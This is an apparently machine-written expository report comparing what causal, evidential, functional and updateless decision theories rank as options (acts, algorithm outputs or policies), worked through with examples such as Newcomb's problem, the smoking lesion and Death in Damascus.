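# What decision theories choose: acts, algorithm outputs and policies in CDT, EDT, FDT, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

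## What can a decision rule choose?

Normative decision theory is the study of what an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and wants, when it is uncertain what will result from its choice. It takes those wants as given. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything able to deliberate and act. The orthodox answer is that the agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Since the 1970s, much of the argument among philosophers has been about how to calculate expected utility. A smaller and mostly more recent literature is about what should count as an option.

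In this report, an *option* is anything a decision rule ranks and can choose. In everyday cases it is an *act*, a physical event at one time and place, such as getting on the bus instead of hailing a taxi. It can also be an *output*, the value that the agent's decision algorithm returns on one input, wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Or it can be a *policy*, a plan for what to do for each observation the agent might make.

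### Expected utility

An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to explain where such numbers come from. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. That sum, each prize's utility weighted by its probability, is the lottery's expected utility.

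The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and leaves every comparison between lotteries unchanged. But a bare ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare lotteries. Suppose one even-chance gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. If only the order of the numbers matters, the top prize could equally be numbered 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and reverse the ranking.

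A lottery has its odds printed on the ticket. Most choices do not, and the agent has to work out how the probability of each outcome depends on the option it takes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write down a general form that leaves this dependence open. In slightly adapted notation, the agent picks

argmax over d of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(d ↪ oⱼ ; x)

Here d ranges over the options, oⱼ ranges over the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of oⱼ, and x is what the agent has observed. P(d ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur if the agent chose d after observing x. "Argmax" means the option that makes the sum largest.

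The hooked arrow is a placeholder that supporters of different decision theories fill in differently. The philosopher James Joyce held that they share one account of value and differ only over the "epistemic perspective" from which the agent should evaluate its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt his view. It fits the older theories well but is less complete for rules that rank policies, because those rules also change what d ranges over.

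### Three places to look in a formula

In a 2019 comparison of decision theories, Issa Rice sorted them by three features of their formulas: what the agent maximises over, whether the observation appears as a condition, and how the option enters the probability.

A decision rule selects an action if d, the variable under its argmax, ranges over actions, and a policy if d ranges over functions from observations to actions. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates two versions of one theory that differ in this way. In the first, the agent maximises over single outputs Y, and in the later version it maximises over mappings f from inputs to outputs. Acts and outputs are harder to tell apart on paper, because "take one box" can name either, and the same letter a often stands under the argmax for both. They differ in which variable the formula sets equal to a. For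 acts, it is a variable for what the agent's body does, and for outputs, a variable for what its algorithm returns. Rice therefore counted acts and outputs together as actions and recorded the difference under the third feature. Separating them makes it clearer that the agent is choosing a different thing in each case.

Decision rules also differ in whether they update on the observation. An agent *updates* if, before valuing its options, it replaces its *prior* (the probabilities it holds before taking its observation into account) with probabilities conditional on the observation. In a formula, updating appears as a condition, P(… | OBS = x). A rule without that condition is *updateless*, which means the agent values its options by the prior. The formula for an updateless rule can still contain x, because an agent choosing its output on input x needs x to identify which output it is choosing,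 and it can use x this way without changing its probabilities.

The last feature is the kind of dependence behind the hooked arrow. In causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities depend on the option causally and not merely evidentially. *Causal dependence* covers what would change if an intervention set the act while everything the act does not cause stayed fixed. *Evidential dependence* is how probable the outcomes are given that the agent takes the option. *Logical dependence* covers what would differ if the agent's algorithm returned a different output, including in copies and predictions of it. Each kind is more a family of related definitions than a finished one. Even for causation, philosophers have argued about the right formal treatment since at least the early 1970s.

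### A forecast and an umbrella

For example, a commuter checks a weather forecast each morning before she leaves the house. Her *observation* is the signal it shows, either "rain" or "dry". She can take her umbrella or leave it at home.

Her prior comes from long experience. The forecast is "rain" on 30% of mornings, and it rains on 80% of those. It is "dry" on the other 70%, and it rains on 10% of those. Before she looks at the forecast, her probability of rain is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If she sees "rain" and raises her probability of rain to 80%, she has updated. Her utilities are 10 for a dry walk with free hands, 7 for a walk with an umbrella in any weather, and 0 for a soaking.

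A policy settles in advance what she does on each signal. Two signals and two actions give four policies:

| Policy | On "rain" | On "dry" | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | 7.0 |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave | 8.4 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | 5.5 |
| Never take it | leave | leave | 6.9 |

The value of the second row, for instance, is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.4. An agent who ranks acts chooses only the cell for the signal she has seen, while an agent who ranks policies chooses a whole row. The number of rows grows fast because k actions and n possible observations make kⁿ policies. With two actions, a forecast with ten grades of rain would give her 1,024 policies.

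She could also skip the table, wait for the signal, update and then choose. After "rain", taking the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 2. After "dry", taking it is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 9. So she takes it on "rain" and leaves it on "dry", which is the best row of the table. This is no accident of the numbers. Write π for a policy and π(x) for the action it prescribes on observation x, and the expected utility of her policy is

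EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | x, π(x))

Each observation has one term, which contains only the action for that observation. The weight P(x) is fixed, so it doesn't change which action is best within its term. So choosing the best action after updating on each observation gives the same result as choosing the best policy from the prior.

The result assumes that the forecast does not depend on what she would do in response to it, and that what happens to her after a "rain" forecast does not depend on what she would have done after a "dry" one. Meteorologists do not predict whether she will take an umbrella. If someone did, and acted on the prediction, either assumption could fail, and the two procedures could then recommend different things.

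### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of an agent under prediction is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. She has since gone, and the agent knows all of this except whether box B contains the million.

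| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, so an extra thousand is worth as much to an agent who has the million as to one who doesn't. The 99% accuracy applies whichever choice an agent makes, so box B is full for about 99 in 100 agents who take only that box and about 1 in 100 who take both.

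Nozick framed the case as a clash between two principles that normally agree. One is to avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better, with the rest of the world held constant. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The other principle is to maximise expected utility. According to the predictor's record, nearly all one-boxers are in the left-hand column and nearly all two-boxers are in the right-hand one. Whether and how the agent should take that record into account depends on what replaces the hooked arrow.

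However, Newcomb's problem can show only whether the agent should treat the content of box B as varying with the option it considers. The problem can't distinguish updating rules from updateless ones, because the agent has no observation about what the predictor did to update on before choosing. It also can't distinguish choosing an output from choosing a policy, because a policy for a single situation has a single entry. Testing those two differences requires problems in which the agent learns something first, or in which several copies of it learn different things.

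### Five rules and three shifts

Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent updates on its observation and then ranks acts. The two differ only in whether they use the causal or the evidential dependence of outcomes on acts. Three changes lead from there to updateless decision theory 1.1 (UDT 1.1). The first replaces the act with the output of the agent's algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes followers of functional decision theory (FDT) as considering which output of their decision function would bring about the best outcomes. The second replaces updated beliefs with the prior, which the agent uses to value its options but does not choose. UDT 1.0 makes both of these changes. The third replaces the single output with a whole policy, which gives UDT 1.1. FDT clearly makes the first change, but whether it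 makes the second depends on a close reading of its formula. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, although their paper works with actions.

The ideas appeared in a different order. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates UDT 1.0 to 13 August 2009, when Wei Dai posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong, and UDT 1.1 to 18 February 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) also dates from 2010. In TDT, a forerunner of FDT, the agent chooses outputs but still updates on observations. FDT, which best isolates the first shift, is the newest of the five theories, and its paper came out on 13 October 2017.

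Dai developed UDT before FDT, and one reason he gave for writing *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) was that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT any time soon. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and to decide what string Y to return. The theory already involved choosing an output without explicit updating, though the name "updateless" came later. Dai corrected his theory six months after the post with UDT 1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares list the 2009 post among several earlier works with ideas reminiscent of FDT, the oldest of which is a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Gauthier.

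## What do causal and evidential decision theory choose?

Since causal and evidential decision theory differ only in the kind of dependence that ties an act to its outcomes, their formulas are almost the same. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, x is again the agent's observation, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is an expectation under her probabilities P. ACT is a variable for what her body does, and a is one of the acts open to her. The evidential rule is

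EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

and the causal rule is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))

An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence. She conditions on x and on having done a, then works out how good that news would be. A CDT agent conditions on x but not on a. She models the act as an intervention, written do(), which requires a further input G, a graph of what causes what. According to *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (Gallow 2020), the orthodox causal view is that an act can give the agent information about things outside her control, but she should leave that information out of her decision.

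A choice between picking up a $1 bill and picking up a $100 bill shows how the evidential and causal evaluations of an act can differ. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we suspect she had a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. So learning that she took the $1 may be good news about her finances. But suppose she took the $100 and no one was buying $1 bills. If she had taken the $1 instead, with everything else unchanged, she would have been $99 poorer.

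### How an intervention works

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He represents a situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For Newcomb's problem, where a 99% reliable predictor has filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave the other box behind, a small graph is enough:

- predisposition → act
- predisposition → prediction → content of box B
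- act → payoff
- content of box B → payoff

Suppose the agent initially thinks she is as likely to one-box as to two-box. Her probability that box B is full is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1/2. She evaluates do(ACT = one-box) as follows.

1. She sets the act to "one-box" and, for the moment, changes nothing else.
2. She cuts the arrow that leads into the act from her predisposition. The act has its value by stipulation now, so it is no longer a clue to what sort of person she is.
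3. She follows the arrows that lead out of the act and recalculates whatever they reach. Here they reach only the payoff.
4. Everything else keeps its old probability, so box B is still full with probability 1/2.

If the agent instead conditions on one-boxing in the same graph, her act is evidence about her predisposition, and therefore about the prediction and the contents of the box. The probability that the box is full rises from 1/2 to 99%.

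The two procedures agree in most everyday decisions, because an act is usually correlated with an outcome only when it helps cause that outcome. Under both, studying raises a student's probability of passing. They disagree when something other than the act's effects, such as a common cause, links the act to something the agent cares about.

### Newcomb's problem

Under EDT, each act has its own probability of a full box. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the sums:

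- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under CDT, the probability p that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is.

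A CDT agent who can follow her own reasoning knows that she will two-box and that the predictor probably foresaw this, so her p is about 1%. She therefore expects about $11,000, the same value the EDT agent assigns to two-boxing. The two agents disagree about the value of one-boxing. At a p of 1%, the CDT agent values it at $10,000, because she thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind would not affect whether the box is full.

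EDT's answer depends on what the agent already believes she will do. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero. She cannot condition on it, so EDT leaves it out of the comparison and she two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, note that extreme enough beliefs about her own act can make an EDT agent do anything. CDT does not have this problem, because an agent can intervene to set an act even if she was sure she would not perform it.

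### The smoking lesion

EDT wins more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but the usual counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people want to smoke, and it also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

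Suppose also that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, for a smoker, 10.8% for a non-smoker, and 50% across the whole population.

| | Chance of cancer under EDT | Value under EDT | Chance of cancer under CDT | Value under CDT |
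|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 89.2% | $109,000 | 50% | $501,000 |
| Abstain | 10.8% | $892,000 | 50% | $500,000 |

The EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent smokes. Most people side with CDT, since abstaining gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. Yet the causal graph has the same shape as the one for Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the predisposition and cancer in place of the empty box. If the shape of the causal graph is all that matters, anyone who smokes in the lesion problem should also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

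### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a reply, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion must influence the agent's choice somehow, presumably by giving her a craving (the "tickle") that she can notice before she decides. Once she has noticed it, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion feels the craving, nobody else does, and whether people give in to it is unrelated to their health. An agent who feels the craving knows she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 99% whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining $10,000. An agent who doesn't feel it has a 1% chance either way, so smoking is worth $991,000 and abstaining $990,000. An EDT agent therefore smokes in both cases, because she takes into account whether she feels the craving, and she doesn't need a causal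 graph to do so.

I find it hard to see the lesion, so described, as much of a problem for EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critics of EDT, go further and recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion example. In their formal version, the agent must choose without knowing her own desires, which Eells thought unrealistic. The statistics are also suspect, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. For the example to work, the agent's figures must come from people who decide differently from her, and she must not realise this.

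The defence also leads an agent who follows EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works from an inclination that she can detect in herself. Once she has detected it, her act gives her no further evidence about the box. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave evidential decision theory its best-known form, later added a test with the same effect. An act passes if it still looks best when the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it. With either addition, an agent who follows EDT smokes and two-boxes, so she gives up the million that made EDT attractive.

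Self-knowledge doesn't help in every case either. In XOR blackmail, a problem due to Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The homeowner receives the letter, which explains all this.

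Given the letter, paying means no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing means termites and a loss of $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays, unless she was already certain that she would refuse. She can't break the link between paying and termites by noticing a craving or hidden inclination, because none explains it. A CDT agent refuses, because her choice doesn't affect whether she has termites. People who pay have termites just as often as people who refuse, but they get their letters when they have no termites, and lose $1,000 each time.

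### The case for causal decision theory

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were elaborating a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would be so". In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box would be full if the agent took only that box is just the probability that it is full. Gibbard and Harper called the quantity calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities an act's "value", which measures how welcome news of the act would be. They called the quantity calculated from the probabilities of conditionals its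 "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals, and argued that a rational agent maximises utility.

Lewis granted that Jeffrey's theory was simple, elegant and powerful, but complained that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His own formula is

U(A) = Σ over K of P(K) · u(A, K)

where each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one for a full box and one for an empty box. Their probabilities are the same for both acts, so two-boxing wins. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses the same formula. He holds that agents should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts are signs of bad outcomes they do not cause.

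Two arguments for two-boxing do not use any formula. The first is dominance, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B. In the second, which Kment traces to Nozick, the agent imagines a version of herself who knows what is in the box. That better-informed self would take both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, so according to the argument, the agent should defer to her now. This is awkward for an EDT agent, because she would also two-box if she could see inside. Once she had updated on what she saw, as EDT requires, her act would give her no further evidence about what is in the box.

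But a dominance argument works only if the states are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a student who decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when it depends on whether he studies. Defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about whether the required independence is causal or evidential. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and that none of these notions is a neutral test.

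Causal decision theorists also have to explain why their agents end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can agree that it is sensible to prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to one-box, but they hold that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes have been filled.

### Causation or counterfactuals?

Gibbard and Harper's formula is about what would happen if you acted, and Lewis's is about what depends causally on what. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that this difference matters and that "counterfactual decision theory", which uses what would happen, is the better theory. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already on its way and will break it. If you make the effort to throw a rock too, yours will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw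 would cause the breakage, so a theory that favours causing good results would seem to favour throwing. But throwing is pointless, because the window would break anyway.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that no version of CDT recommends the throw. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. The throw would cause the breakage but would not influence whether the window breaks, and CDT is about influence. The do operator gives the same result, since the window breaks whether we set the act to "throw" or "don't throw".

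Gallow also shows why the word "counterfactual" is not enough by itself. After someone two-boxes against a perfect predictor, it sounds right to say that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. It can also sound right to say that if she had one-boxed, the opaque box would still have been empty. Only the second reading supports two-boxing, and it is the one that holds fixed everything the choice does not causally influence.

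Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology. The founders' formulas differ mostly in how much they take to be settled about what would happen if you acted. If it is not settled how a coin would land, then "if you bet, you would win" and "if you bet, you would lose" may both be false, in which case Gibbard and Harper's formula gives each a probability of zero. A bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 on heads would then be worth $0, so it would be acceptable. Lewis avoids this by letting his hypotheses specify chances instead of results.

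### The case for evidential decision theory

One traditional argument for EDT is that it uses only the agent's probabilities and utilities, while CDT also requires an account of causation, about which philosophers disagree. EDT also once had the advantage of a representation theorem. Jeffrey supplied a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility by his formula. But Brad Armendt proved a representation theorem for CDT in 1986, and Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both theories. The other traditional argument is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem.

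Arif Ahmed has added cases with no predictor in which CDT seems to go wrong. In one that Kment discusses, you can raise your arm or leave it down, and either way you are betting on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, made it inevitable that you would leave your arm down.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
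| Leave it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

An agent who is certain that the universe is deterministic is offered a bet on the proposition that the past and the laws of nature determine that she will leave her arm down. If she raises her arm, she wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she leaves it down, she wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She has no influence over the past or the laws, so on the usual reading of CDT the proposition has the same probability, p, whatever she does. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and leaving it down is worth 11p − 10, so a CDT agent raises it. But if she raises it, the proposition is false and she loses $1, and she can know in advance both that this will happen and that she would have won $1 by leaving it down. An EDT agent leaves her arm down and wins $1.

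This case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because nobody has set out to reward a particular kind of agent. A causal theorist can reply that if you had acted differently, the distant past would have been very slightly different. If so, CDT gives the right answer in this case. But Kment constructs another bet, on what yesterday's actual state makes inevitable, where CDT still fails. According to the abstract of Ahmed's 2013 paper on PhilArchive, CDT can escape his counterexample only by a change that commits it to incompatibilism, the view that free choice cannot exist if determinism is true.

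On Kment's own solution, an agent should evaluate her act as EDT does to the extent that she thinks facts beyond her influence already determine it, and otherwise as CDT does. The solution gives the intuitive answers in Ahmed's cases, but it requires restricting the dominance principle.

### One event in one place

Causal and evidential decision theory use the same concept of an option. For example, an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, who is in a separate room and reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

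A CDT agent defects because her act doesn't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. Each agent chooses what her own body does in her own room. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent intervenes on a "token", a single occurrence of the act, and the ACT in the EDT formula stands for the same occurrence.

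The twin's act is then one more fact about the world. It would be a cause of the agent's act if the twin chose first and told her, and an effect if the twin waited to see what she did. When the two are in separate rooms, their acts are only correlated. The EDT agent takes this correlation into account, and the CDT agent does not. The same is true of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Neither theory's formula has a variable for the result of the reasoning that the agent and her twin share.

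## What changes when the option is an algorithm's output?

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. She asks what would follow if the function returned one answer instead of another, with her act and everything else that computes or predicts the function changing together. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although no signal passes between them. This holds even if the calculators differ in design, as long as both work properly.

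Levinstein and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence* and count causal dependence as a special case of it. What a scribe in Paris copies down from her calculator depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match isn't subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one. Levinstein and Soares also require copies, meaning implementations of the same function, to give identical results even in situations the agent only imagines.

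### A node for the function

Timeless decision theory (TDT) already contained the shift from acts to outputs. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide, a TDT agent starts with a standard causal model in which some nodes represent logical facts, and then works out counterfactuals in the standard way. In the same notation as the CDT formula, her rule is

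TDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, do(TDT(P, G, x) = a))

This is the CDT formula with a different variable inside do(), and it still conditions on the observation x. A CDT agent sets ACT, while a TDT agent sets TDT(P, G, x), the variable for her algorithm's output given her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x.

The FDT formula is shorter:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

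An FDT agent does not condition on OBS = x, and x only helps to name the node on which she intervenes. This can change her choice when she sees something informative before choosing. She sees nothing informative in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy or the smoking lesion, so TDT and FDT agents choose alike in those cases.

FDT(P, G, x) can appear on both sides of the equation without circularity, because on the left it is the answer the agent is about to compute, while inside do() it is a variable in her model that stands for that answer. She can have this variable before she knows the answer, just as she could have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048 before doing the sum. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene also shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

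A harder problem is that the function has only one output on a given input, so all but one of the agent's suppositions about that output are logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what follows from an impossible supposition, so they require the graph G to record what depends on the function's output, much as CDT requires a causal graph.

### Newcomb's problem with a function node

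FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem differs from CDT's only in that the arrows to the act and the prediction start from the output of the agent's decision function instead of from her predisposition.

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of the act and the prediction | predisposition | output of the decision function |
| Node the agent sets | act | output of the decision function |
| Arrow she cuts | predisposition → act | none |
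| What changes as a result | payoff | act, prediction, content of box B, payoff |

The FDT agent reasons as follows.

1. She sets the function's output to "one-box".
2. Her act takes that value, and so does the prediction, unless the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes.
3. Box B is then full with probability 99%, so the option is worth $990,000.
4. She starts again with the output set to "two-box". Box B is now full with probability 1%, so the option is worth $11,000.

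An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs for one-boxing and two-boxing, because conditioning on her act changes the probability of anything correlated with it. For the FDT agent, the probability of a full box changes only because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction. The FDT agent can also evaluate an output she is certain she won't give, which an EDT agent cannot do.

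An FDT agent one-boxes even though she can foresee that she will and is therefore 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she doesn't take the extra $1,000 as well because, when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines her function returning "two-box", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her act while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, but she doesn't think a signal travels back in time.

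They make the same complaint about the dominance argument for two-boxing. They claim that holding the prediction fixed while the act changes is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that when a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, the theorist imagines a scenario in which your decision function returns "one-box" and the box holds whatever it already held. This scenario is possible because the predictor can err. His reply works for a fallible predictor, but it is harder to apply to an exact copy.

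### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two identical deterministic agents who play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each knows the other is identical.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are the agent's own payoffs. In the CDT graph, her act and the copy's act are separate nodes with no arrow between them. Defecting gives her one point more whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects, as she would against a psychological twin. The copy defects too, and each gets 1.

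The FDT graph has one function node with an arrow to each act. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both agents cooperate, for a payoff of 2. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. She ignores the outcomes worth 3 and 0 because identical deterministic agents with identical inputs cannot produce them.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that CDT gives the right advice in a slightly different case, where a programmer can rewrite one of the agents after the copying and before the game. She should make that agent defect, because its act no longer depends on the function the two agents shared, and the other agent will still cooperate.

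### Death in Damascus

"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Levinstein and Soares, takes its title from a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing costs $1,000.

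A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so she should flee. But once she expects to flee, she should stay. Joyce's proposal lets her settle on probabilities at which the two acts look equally good, here 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing, but she dies either way. An FDT agent treats what is written in Death's appointment book as depending on the output of her decision function. She sees that she will lose the million whatever she does, so she stays to save the $1,000.

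Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the CDT agent a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict the coin, so deciding by it would give her a 50% chance of living. She declines, even though she knows she will certainly die without it. When she compares her options, she treats Death's location as independent of hers, so she calculates as if she already had at least a 50% chance. This looks like a serious problem for CDT, although Schwarz doubts that many causal decision theorists would agree that it gets such cases wrong.

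### The smoking lesion

An FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem, as a CDT agent does, while a naive EDT agent abstains because smoking is correlated with cancer. The FDT agent's graph for this problem differs from her graph for Newcomb's problem because a lesion, unlike a predictor, doesn't model her reasoning. The smoking lesion graph therefore has an arrow from the function to her act but none from the function to cancer. The chance of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes, so she smokes for the extra $1,000.

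Yudkowsky and Soares work through a more careful version. The lesion is supposed to make people like smoking, so they give the agent one of two utility functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. An agent with different utilities runs a different decision function, so the graph needs two function nodes, and the lesion determines which of them controls the act. The agent cannot tell which function she is running. Suppose she has the lesion and assigns probability p to having it. Her function controls her act only if the lesion is present, so the expected value of smoking is p × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking, and she smokes.

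| | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | defect | smoke |
| EDT, without the tickle defence | one-box | cooperate | abstain |
| FDT | one-box | cooperate | smoke |

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She accepts the first, provided it takes effect before the prediction, because it will cause the predictor to fill the box, but she rejects the second because it will not affect whether she gets cancer. So the two problems differ in some way that matters even by causal standards.

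The argument shows that the problems differ before the boxes are filled, but not that the difference should still count afterwards, which two-boxers deny. FDT's answers in the table also depend on where someone draws the arrows, though the descriptions of these problems make that fairly easy to decide.

### Copies, equivalent programs and similar reasoners

An exact copy of the agent runs the same program on the same inputs, so a single function node represents both agents, and choosing its output fixes what both do. The same is true of two programs with different code that return the same output on every input, like calculators of different makes, provided the agent knows they are equivalent. This is because the node represents the function's value and not its code. A predictor with an accurate but imperfect model of the agent can be modelled by adding a chance of error, as in Newcomb's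 problem.

People who merely reason alike are much harder to represent in FDT. Each decision node is FDT(P, G, x), with the utilities entering through V, so two people who differ in their beliefs, graph, observation or utilities strictly have different nodes. The formula doesn't determine whether the output at one node bears on the output at another. G must already contain any such dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependences perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to Arbital, TDT may be unable to represent anything more complicated than the exact same algorithm running in two places.

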